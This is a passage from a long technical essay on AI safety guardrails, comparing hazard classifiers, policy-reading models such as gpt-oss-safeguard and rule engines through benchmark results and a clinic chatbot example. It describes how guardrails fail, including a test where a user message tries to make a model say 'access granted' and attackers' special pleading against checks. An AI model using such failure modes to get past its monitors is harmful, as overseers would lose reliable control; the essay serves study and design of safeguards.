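*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 fixed categories in Llama Guard, Meta's family of open safety classifiers, and six in ShieldGemma. It describes OpenAI's moderation list as hierarchical and focused on US law. Other researchers borrow from the hazard list in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses that list as the basis for its benchmark's ten domains, which include privacy, fraud, defamation and specialized advice.

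OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions" as separate categories. That separation is already a value judgement, because someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves probably needs support, while a text that explains how to do it needs blocking.

Lists also differ in which hazards they include. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a text and image guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its default taxonomy has more than 80 types of risk, and its top-level categories include animal abuse and politically sensitive content.

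A company turns such a list into a classifier in four steps:

1. Policy staff write a definition of each category.
2. Annotators apply the definitions to thousands of texts and label each one.
3. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels.
4. In use, the classifier receives a text and returns a category or a score.

The definitions play no part in the last step. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the company changes a definition, it has to retrain the classifier, usually on new labels. No one can trace a verdict to a clause of the policy, which was also the problem with Delphi.

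A classifier can therefore do well under one policy and badly under another. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier has a strict setting and a loose one that treat borderline content differently. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the strict setting did slightly better than the loose one on requests from the WildGuardMix dataset (an F1 of 0.89 against 0.86) but much worse on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset (0.68 against 0.80), most likely because the two datasets' annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless content in different places.

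Piao and colleagues labelled one set of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which bans "any image showing a kiss or physical intimacy between individuals".

Llama Guard is a partial exception because it can take a written policy at runtime (Pham, Vu and colleagues, *UNIGUARD*, 2026). According to Piao and colleagues, users can exempt categories from its list, but structural changes require retraining. Llama Guard can also fail to follow a policy it is given. Pham and colleagues measured an F1 of just 13% for Llama Guard 3 on DynaBench, a test that supplies a policy with each conversation.

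### Programmable rails

In NeMo Guardrails, the developer chooses the checks and sets them up as "rails", which run at fixed points in a conversation, such as before the user's message reaches the model or before the reply reaches the user. A rail can run ordinary code, call a hazard classifier or ask a language model. With the toolkit's "self-check" rail, the developer writes a policy into a prompt and a language model decides whether the message complies. The toolkit controls when that check runs, but the quality of the verdict depends on the policy and the model that applies it.

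*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) includes the self-check in a test of whether guardrails respect authorization, with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. It uses Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, as a control. Deleting a customer's record isn't harmful content, and whether it is allowed depends on who asks, so a hazard taxonomy fits this task poorly.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

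In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that apply whatever policy the developer supplies. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Each takes a policy and the content to classify, which can be a user's message, a model's reply or a whole chat. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The model therefore does the grounding and the evaluation, while the developer decides what to do with the verdict and other software enforces that decision.

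The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it whenever its judgement matched that of human experts. This taught the model to derive the label from the policy.

OpenAI recommends the models when a harm is new or still changing, when there are too few examples to train a classifier, or when label quality matters more than speed. It suggests that a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. A general hazard taxonomy would probably have no category for either.

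Developers can read the model's reasoning, and if the model has misunderstood a policy clause, they can rewrite the clause and run the same text again. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is applying, so it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision than a rule engine's log would be.

The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the guardrail. OpenAI ran a related test in which a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, each less often than the general-purpose model it was built from. These figures come from a chat setting, for which the models aren't intended, so the rates may differ in classification. The result is still a concern because a guardrail has to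 process text from people who want to get around it.

### One message under two policies

Suppose the clinic uses such a model to check its chatbot's replies to anyone other than the patient. Here are two versions of its policy.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Stating a patient's diagnosis, treatment or test results | Stating or implying a patient's diagnosis, treatment or test results. Naming a department that treats mainly one disease counts as implying a diagnosis |
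| Allowed | Giving the date, time and department of an appointment | Giving the date and time of an appointment |
| Exception | The patient's file contains a consent that names the recipient | The same |

With no consent on file, the chatbot drafts its usual reply to the daughter: "Your mother has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at ten."

Under version 1, the right verdict is "allowed", because the reply states no diagnosis, treatment or result and the policy explicitly permits naming the department. Under version 2, the right verdict is "forbidden", because oncology departments treat cancer. The clinic can switch versions by editing a few lines, whereas a classifier trained on labels from version 1 would keep allowing the reply until someone retrained it.

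Version 1 is a bad policy, but a guardrail that follows it has to let the reply through. This may be hard for a language model, because the reply looks like a privacy violation and the model has learned elsewhere that privacy violations are wrong. A model that blocks the reply under both versions would do less damage here, but the clinic couldn't rely on it to follow the next edit to the policy.

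A language model can recognise what "oncology" implies, but to apply the exception it still needs the recipient's identity and the consent record from the clinic's software.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the models on an internal dataset with several policies at once and on two public datasets. The public ones were its own moderation dataset from 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to an open-source chatbot. In the table, gpt-5-thinking is a general-purpose reasoning model from 2025, and the gpt-oss models are those OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard.

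| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy is low partly because an item counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy supplied. If a model is right with probability p under each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole item right with probability pᵏ. An accuracy of 46.3% would then correspond to about 93% on each policy if there were ten policies, or about 86% if there were five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

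The extra training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller model's by 11.5, putting both slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking.

The models score much closer together on the public sets. gpt-oss-safeguard did best on the 2022 set, but its lead over Safety Reasoner isn't statistically significant, and it scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat. Much smaller classifiers aren't far behind. Pham and colleagues report F1 scores of 78.8% and 74.7% on the same two benchmarks for a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, about 200 times fewer than the larger OpenAI model. The comparison is rough because the two teams may not have used identical setups, but it suggests that a model that reads policies is most useful for rules that no existing classifier covers.

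OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures for the difference. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Companies still build them. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A dedicated classifier makes sense for this category because a company's policy on it is unlikely to change often.

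### Policies with exceptions

The clinic's policy has one exception. Real policies often have many, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well guardrails cope with them. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies:

- The first has about 16 rules that apply independently of one another.
- The second adds exceptions and conditional rules, for a total of about 29.
- The third has a similar structure but expresses everything in invented concepts, so a model can't fall back on what it already knows about safety.

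The guardrail has to list every rule that the conversation violates.

In one conversation, a chatbot advises a user on using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its advice is general information, not legal advice. When the user is under deadline pressure, an exception waives this rule and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has cleared it. The user has a deadline and the chatbot gives neither warning, so it has violated the exception, not the basic rule. A guardrail that overlooks the exception will identify the wrong rule.

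The table shows how often two models listed exactly the right rules. In the "one rule at a time" rows, the model judged each rule separately and was given the relevant parts of the policy already organised.

| Model | Policy supplied as | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
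| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Exact match is again a strict measure, since each conversation violates five to seven rules on average, but its strictness doesn't explain the drop from 38.6% to 2.0%. Of the rules that either gpt-oss-safeguard or the answer key listed as violated, the two disagreed on 18% when the rules were independent and 52% when rules had exceptions. Some of the disagreement may come from the answer key, because language models wrote the policies and decided the labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with those labels more than 90% of the time on the samples they reviewed.

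When rules were independent, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only reported or rejected it. When rules had exceptions, models tended to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

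Judging one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model seems able to apply most of the rules individually but not to combine them. But judging rules separately takes about 29 judgements per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong with which rule. Defeasible logic already handles the exceptions reliably once an author has ranked the rules. A designer could therefore have the model judge whether each rule's conditions hold and let a rule engine combine the answers.

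### A fast classifier in front of a slow reasoner

Even a single judgement per message can take too much time or compute on a large platform, so OpenAI combines Safety Reasoner with small classifiers. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a fast classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what was flagged. Sometimes this review happens while the user is already reading the reply, and OpenAI can step in if there is a problem. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

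Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful. A fast classifier catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it sends 980 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones to the slower model. The slower model reviews about 51,000 messages instead of a million. If it catches 90% of the harmful messages it reviews and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it produces 882 correct flags and 999 false ones.

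The slower model alone would have caught 900 harmful messages but wrongly flagged 19,980 harmless ones. Pairing the models cuts false flags by 95% but misses 18 more harmful messages. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because the slower model is more likely to flag a harmless message if the first classifier did. The system also can't catch the 20 harmful messages the first classifier misses, since the slower model never reviews them, which is why OpenAI chooses classifiers with high recall for the first step.

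SingGuard does both jobs with a single model. In its hybrid mode, it first produces only the word "safe" or "unsafe", and a program calculates how confident it was:

confidence = P(chosen word) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.3, its confidence in "unsafe" is 0.6/0.9, or 67%. The program accepts the answer if this confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model goes through the policy rule by rule. When Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on policies with changed rules, the fast mode was 71.95% accurate and took 0.43 seconds per item, while the slow mode was 74.15% accurate and took 7.28 seconds. The hybrid mode, which uses the slow route only when confidence is below the threshold, was 73.83% accurate and took 0.67 seconds. At those speeds, it can't have used the slow route for more than about 9% of items.

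Whether written reasoning helps seems to depend on the task. More reasoning improved GPT-5.5's results in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, mostly on the policies with exceptions or invented concepts. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers immediately. After the first stage of training, the immediate version had an average F1 of 72.9% and the reasoning version 64.0%. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out how rules interact but can't recover a detail it has misread in a picture.

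Other teams are trying to reduce the computation that the reasoning requires. *LPG* replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps that are meant to preserve the user's intent and the relevant clauses. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a small model to decide when to reason, and discourages it from reasoning on easy examples.

### Guardrails under changed rules

An editable policy is only useful if the verdicts change with it. SingGuard treats its taxonomy as a default that operators can narrow, extend or replace with their own rules. Bai and colleagues trained it on examples in which the same content has different labels under different policies. They tested it on 2,000 items, split equally among four situations. The table compares its slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size.

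| Default verdict | Change to the policy | Right verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule replaces the old one and also covers the item | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | The new rules don't cover the item | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | The rule that covered the item is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | A new rule bans the item | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
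| Average | | | 64.65% | 74.15% |

All of SingGuard's gain comes from the two situations where the right verdict is "unsafe". Across all four situations, its recall is 66%, against 45% for Qwen, while its false positive rate is only slightly higher, at 18% against 16%, so flagging more of everything does not fully explain the gain. But SingGuard enforced new bans only 57% of the time, and at that rate a company that adds a rule in response to a scandal would miss more than four in ten violations of it.

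Song and colleagues tested the same ability on images only. Their benchmark has 28 policies, which combine seven types of risk with different settings. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy bans it everywhere. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and majority votes settled disagreements. A program then labeled the images by applying each policy's rules to those facts, so the benchmark uses a symbolic check to produce the answers for testing learned checks.

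Almost every image in the benchmark is acceptable under some policies and not under others, which allows a stricter measure than F1. This measure pairs a policy that allows an image with one that prohibits it, and gives credit only if the model judges the image correctly under both. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the policy scores zero.

| Model | F1, policies like those in training | F1, held-out policies | Paired score, policies like those in training | Paired score, held-out policies |
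|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 89.1 | 91.1 | Not measured | Not measured |

(Only PolicyShiftGuard trained on these policies, so "like those in training" applies to that model alone.)

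The small Qwen model's results show why the paired score is necessary. On the first group of policies, its accuracy was 50% and its paired score was 2.0, so it must have flagged nearly every image whatever the policy. Yet its F1 there was 65.9, close to Gemini's.

PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell by almost 20 points on policies it hadn't trained on, which put it behind Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google. PolicyShiftGuard's paired score hardly fell and remained the best in the comparison. It had evidently learned to change its answer when the policy changed, but it made more mistakes about what the new policy allowed. Gemini took about 36 times as long per image, so PolicyShiftGuard may still be more practical for a busy platform.

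Pham and colleagues found a similar limit for text. Their small guardrail, UniGuard, is trained on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats such as a prompt, a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. None of these include a written policy. When they added examples with policies, UniGuard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether agents break a given policy, rose from 64.78 to 70.26. On the other two benchmarks, it rose by less than half a point. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's training set, so the model probably learned that benchmark's kind of policy rather than how to read policies in general.

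PolicyGuard-4B, a more specialised model unrelated to Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard, shows the same pattern. It scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1 on a benchmark of agent records that doesn't supply a policy.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard, and other teams were still using it as a baseline in October 2026. One of those teams' models, *AdaGuard*, has four billion parameters and scored 88.2 on a test with policies supplied at runtime, ahead of all the other dedicated guardrails in the comparison. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, scored 88.8. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of whole policies, general-purpose frontier models also beat gpt-oss-safeguard at every level. Following a written policy may therefore depend mostly on general language ability. If so, the main advantage of a dedicated guardrail is that it's cheaper and faster.

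### Training data from a written constitution

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes constitutional classifiers, which use a written policy only before deployment, when a language model generates training examples from it. Bai and colleagues produced part of SingGuard's data in a similar way, although SingGuard also reads the policy at runtime. For each category, models wrote harmful requests and replies, harmless ones on similar subjects, refusals and safe answers. The team kept an example only if its intended label matched one assigned independently in a separate step.

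This removes much of the labelling work, and the finished classifier can be as fast as any other. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples instead of hiring annotators, but it still has to retrain the classifier. The classifier's quality depends on how accurately the generating model applied the rules. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-checks between several models can't fully remove the biases of the models that produced the data. If those models all apply a clause wrongly in the same way, the classifier will learn the error, and no later step will check its decisions against the written rules.

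## How each design handles cases nobody anticipated

Whoever builds a guardrail has to write its rules or collect its examples before users turn up with their requests. Suppose a patient of the clinic has died, and her son asks the chatbot to write him a birthday message in her voice, based on the messages she sent the clinic over the years. Nobody thought of this when writing the rules. The check can fail in four ways:

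- *Missing term.* The ontology has no term for imitating a real person, so no rule can mention it.
- *Missed grounding.* The ontology has the term "health information", and the draft mentions "my Tuesday drip", but the grounding step doesn't recognise this as chemotherapy.
- *Silence.* The ontology has terms for imitation and for dead patients, and the grounding step finds both, but no rule covers the combination.
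- *Conflict.* One rule lets next of kin see a dead patient's messages, another forbids disclosing health information without a consent that names the recipient, and nobody has ranked the two.

A rule engine can detect when no rule applies or when two rules conflict, and it can then refuse or refer the case to a person. If the ontology lacks a relevant term, or the system fails to link part of the case to a term the ontology has, the engine doesn't detect the problem. It reaches a verdict as usual, and nothing in the log distinguishes that verdict from a correct one.

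Any of the designs can fail in any of these ways, but each has a typical weakness.

| Design | Typical failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Conflict | Clauses learned from separate cases favour opposite actions, and the program declares a tie |
| Ethical governor | Missed grounding | The robot's perception misclassifies a building, so the prohibition that protects it doesn't apply |
| Pac-Man supervisor | Silence | No rule forbids a move that makes a violation unavoidable |
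| Atf and Lewis's Prolog layer | Missing term | The only terms are levels of uncertainty, so a confident breach of privacy passes |
| Moral foundations dictionaries | Missed grounding | A fraud in plain words contains no listed word |
| AgenticRei | Missed grounding | The extractor labels a cancer file as a general document, and the ban doesn't apply |
| Preconditions inside tools | Silence | A tool that lacks the precondition runs anyway |
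| Hazard classifiers | Missing term | A new kind of abuse belongs to no category |
| Written policies read by a model | Conflict | The model applies a rule where an exception should override it, or the reverse |

Delphi doesn't fit the scheme. It has no rules that could be silent, so it gives a verdict on anything.

### Four detectors and one rule

The clinic's disclosure rule needs four facts before it can fire. If the grounding step detects each fact 90% of the time and its misses are independent, the rule fires in about 66% of the cases where it should (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). For the rule to fire in 90% of those cases, the grounding step would have to detect each fact about 97.4% of the time.

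Independence is a strong assumption. The rule would fire 90% of the time if all four detectors failed on the same texts, and 60% of the time if no two ever failed together. The rate for real detectors is probably in between, since odd wording is likely to make several fail at once.

If the clinic's database supplies two of the facts and is always right about them, the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Triggering the rule on any one of the four facts wouldn't solve the problem, because the chatbot would then refuse to tell patients their own results.

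### When no rule applies

A default-allow check lets through whatever no rule forbids. Lexicons, hazard classifiers and tool preconditions all work this way, so the son would get his message. A default-deny check, such as AgenticRei's, would refuse his request. The better default depends on what share of unforeseen requests is harmful and how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a harmful request through is 20 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, default-deny is better whenever more than one in 21 unforeseen requests (about 5%) is harmful. Escalating to a member of staff seems better than either default for a request like the son's, where reasonable people might disagree.

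Default-deny blocks an action only when no permission fires, so it doesn't stop an action that a broad permission wrongly allows. Suppose the clinic permits messages to next of kin and, with higher priority, forbids sending health information without consent. If the grounding step doesn't recognize the "Tuesday drip" as health information, only the permission fires and the message goes out. Narrower permissions would help, but they have more conditions for the grounding step to miss. With the same 90% detectors, a permission with four conditions would wrongly refuse about a third of legitimate requests.

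### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt that anyone could ever close every gap by adding rules or defining terms. People define a word to distinguish it from the alternatives they have in mind, such as gold from other metals, and leave it undefined in every other respect. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) quotes some of his examples. Would a substance be gold if it passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation? Would the cat next door still be a cat if it grew to a gigantic size?

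Waismann called this property open texture. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* distinguishes it from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy. A rule can make "tall" precise by setting a height, for example, but it can't settle questions that nobody has thought to ask.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the core and lack others. His examples are more ordinary than Waismann's, and Zeifert treats the difference as one of degree. Hart's kind matters more for guardrails because such cases will arise in practice. Some of the clinic chatbot's replies will name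 a hospital ward or a special diet, for example, and someone will have to decide whether those are health information.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that a rule could go wrong even in its core cases. In his example, recounted in Schauer (2008), a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, so the grounding is correct and the rule applies, yet it seems absurd to ban the memorial. The rule lacks an exception because nobody had a reason to write one, and neither default helps because a rule did apply.

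Company codes of ethics are full of open-textured words. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi discuss a customer service code that promises correspondence that is "easy to understand, professional and accurate". They argue that experts can't spell out such terms for every situation, so their program learns rules from judged cases, using inductive logic programming as GenEth does. In their example, an employee promotes a product as environmentally friendly when this is irrelevant to the customer's question. From three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, the program learns that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and isn't relevant.

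Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and that word is as open to interpretation as "professional". In the examples, every unethical answer was both a slogan and irrelevant, and every acceptable answer was neither, so they don't show how to judge the slogan when a customer has asked whether the product is environmentally friendly.

### Features that change sides

Open texture concerns whether a term applies, while moral particularism raises a doubt about what follows when it does. Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or make no difference. He calls this the holism of reasons and thinks it holds for reasons of every kind. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone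 who has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue things look, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In ethics, it may be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to do it.

A chatbot would meet more ordinary cases. A reassuring tone counts in favour of a reply to a patient who is nervous about a blood test, but against a reply to one with chest pain, because it might stop them from calling an ambulance.

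GenEth can't represent a reversal like this. Its clauses set only lower bounds on each duty, so doing better on a duty can never make an action rank lower. If the ethicist added a duty to get people urgent care, GenEth could learn that urgent care outweighs reassurance, but it could not learn that the reassurance itself was a fault. This may not matter for a guardrail, as long as the ethicist thinks of the chest pain case.

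### The generalists' replies

Generalists, who hold that moral judgement does depend on principles, sometimes reply by making the principles more complicated. For example, a promise is a reason to act, provided that the act isn't immoral and nobody extracted the promise under duress. Dancy objects that such a list of conditions has no obvious end. He also argues that the absence of duress only allows a promise to be a reason to act, and isn't itself a reason.

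That second objection matters for a theory of morality, but a guardrail only needs to reach the right verdict, whichever part of the rule counts as the reason. The endless list of conditions is a bigger problem because the grounding step has to detect each one. If it is right about each of ten conditions 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it is right about all ten only about 35% of the time.

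Another reply is to keep a fixed core of duties. On Ross's theory, basic duties such as keeping promises always count the same way, and only the reasons derived from them vary. A generalist could say that whether reassurance counts in an act's favour varies because it is just a means of sparing people distress, while preventing harm always counts in an act's favour. Dancy looks for counterexamples in the core too, such as someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. Few guardrails will ever face such a case, so a fixed core looks workable for them, if the grounding step can connect a soothing sentence to the harm it might cause.

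The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a reply that accepts holism. Whether a reason counts for or against an act may change between cases in regular ways, which a finite set of rules could describe. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people with practical wisdom reliably judge new cases correctly, and could hardly do so unless the reasons and the conditions that defeat them were finite in number. Some critics answer that even wise people may fail in utterly novel circumstances.

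This reply is the most useful to engineers because defeasible rules already have the right form. In Richard Holton's version, "lying is wrong" means "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. But a rule engine can test that condition only against the rules and facts it has, so if nobody wrote the exception, it infers that there isn't one.

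Rules also have a practical advantage, regardless of who is right about morality. Dancy acknowledges that special pleading is a real worry, because people can always find some difference between their own case and one where the duty is plain. Attackers routinely use special pleading against guardrails, and a rule that ignores irrelevant details is harder to manipulate this way than a model like Delphi.

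The philosophical arguments matter least in practice for an agent with a narrow job, like the airline's, though even there code couldn't enforce every requirement.

### Limits on learning from data

If rules can't cover everything, a designer might have a machine learn ethics from records of human behaviour or from books on the subject. Rivelli (2025), in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, argues that this also requires human ethical choices. He starts from David Hume's point that no description of what people do implies what they ought to do. A car that learns from aggressive drivers, for example, will put speed before pedestrians' safety. Books on ethics contain claims about what people ought to do, but these claims contradict one another, and nothing in the data determines which to follow.

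Rivelli then cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm beats the others on average across all possible problems. An algorithm succeeds only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem, and people choose those assumptions. His example is a hospital model that sorts patients into high and low risk. A threshold of 0.80 for "high risk" avoids false alarms and saves money, but the model will miss more early, subtle cases. Rivelli adds that putting any norm into practice involves the competing claims of the people it affects, though he concedes this is a weaker obstacle.

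His conclusion is modest, since few makers of classifiers would deny that they made choices. The no-free-lunch step is also weaker than it sounds, because it averages over problems in which similar cases have unrelated answers, and moral judgements are presumably more regular. But the argument helps explain how a learned judge handles an unforeseen case. It has no way to signal that no rule applies, so its answer depends on assumptions its makers chose, perhaps without realising that they had an ethical side. Those assumptions may not transfer to new cases, and PolicyShiftGuard's lower F1 on policies it hadn't trained on is a mild example.

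### From abstract values to new cases

An ontology could consist of a few abstract values, such as fairness and loyalty, if a language model could work out what they require in a situation nobody foresaw. Three studies from 2025 tested parts of this ability on models that are now well behind the best.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, split the task into two steps. The model first derives a precept from a value, for example what sanctity requires of a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. It then judges whether the consequences of an action satisfy or violate that precept. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini generated the scenarios and sample arguments, using moral foundations as the values, and human judges rated the arguments. The team used these ratings to train a classifier, which graded what 18 open models wrote. The table shows how often four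 of these models passed.

| Model | Deriving a precept | Applying a precept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 80.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 47.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 40.2% | 25.3% |

Seventeen of the 18 models applied precepts better than they derived them. The exception was the tiny Llama in the last row. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the classifier agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time on each task. The comparison is also uneven, because a derivation had to be fairly convincing to pass, while an application only had to be correct. The study also left out reasoning models, and the gap might be narrower for them. Still, the result suggests that people should write the precepts and leave the model to apply them, as happens with a written policy. That doesn't help with the son's request, because nobody has written a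 precept for it.

Another approach is to put a theory of values into the prompt. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with 12 open models on four sets of moral questions, each with two possible answers. They compared three kinds of prompt with one that asked only for the answer:

- Asking the model to reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.6 points.
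- Asking it to reason with Shalom Schwartz's list of ten universal values and the ethics of care raised accuracy by 3.7 points.
- Asking it to reason from first principles, with no list of values, raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, the value framework improved on plain reasoning by only 0.1 points, though they conclude that explicit moral structure helps. Even that comparison favored the framework, because the team had picked it as the best of 32 pairings of a value system with an ethical theory after trying them all on two of the models and the same four datasets. The models had probably already learned the framework's content, as with the word lists in MoVa.

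The third study, *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025), concerns grounding. It tested whether models thought sentences expressed an obligation, with and without words such as "must" and "should". For example, "You should have an umbrella when it rains" gives advice but doesn't impose a duty. GPT-4o found an obligation in 2% of such everyday sentences without these words and 98% with them. The words also affected people's judgments, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding one raised the average human rating of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

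Asking whether each sentence was "deontic" probably exaggerated the effect, because linguists also use that term for words like "must". When the models were asked instead whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o's rate on everyday sentences fell to almost zero, though some other models still based their answers on the keyword. The keywords also made little difference in 110 scenarios where the model had to decide whether an obligation still held for someone unable to fulfil it.

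Showing the models two positive and two negative examples and asking them to reason cut the average rate of false obligations from 88% to 28%. A guardrail that uses a model to extract duties from text would need similar examples, as well as tests on duties stated without a keyword, such as a father's duty to keep his children's emergency contacts up to date. When sentences chosen because they involve obligations lacked "must" or a similar word, GPT-4o recognised the obligation in only 6% of them.

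## What it takes to keep the rules current

Suppose that, after the son asks for a birthday message in his dead mother's voice, the clinic bans its chatbot from imitating patients without their consent. Someone then has to add this ban to the check, and how much work that takes depends on the check's design.

### One new ban in five designs

| Design | Who can make the change | What it can affect | How to test it | When it takes effect |
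|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth principle | An ethicist, by entering cases | Every clause | Compare the old and new principles on a list of situations | After relearning, once the grounding step can score the new feature |
| Deontic rules | Someone who can write formal rules | The new rule and any rule it conflicts with | Search for conflicts, then run sample cases | On loading, if the grounding step can detect an imitation |
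| Lexicon | Anyone | Every text that contains the new word | Count the new flags on old texts | At once |
| Trained classifier | A machine learning team | Every verdict | Rerun the old test sets and add a new one | After labelling and retraining |
| Written policy read by a model | Anyone who writes clearly | Mostly the new clause | Run messages with known right answers | On the next message |

With GenEth, the ethicist would enter the son's request as a case where declining is the better action. The existing duties might not distinguish it from a harmless request, such as one for a birthday message in the son's own name, where writing the message is better. The two cases would then contradict each other, and GenEth would prompt the ethicist for a new feature, here imitation. Because the program relearns from the lowest bounds, clauses on unrelated matters can change too. The new clauses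 will still give the right verdict on every case the ethicist has entered, but verdicts on other situations may change.

A deontic rule base is easier to extend because the old rules stay as they are. In AgenticRei, the clinic might not need a new ban, since an existing ban on deception would cover imitation once the ontology listed imitation as a kind of deception. Most of the work would go into the extractor, which would have to recognise imitation in free text.

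A lexicon can't express this ban, because no word in "Happy birthday, darling, and wear your scarf. Love, Mum" distinguishes it from a message a living mother asked the chatbot to draft.

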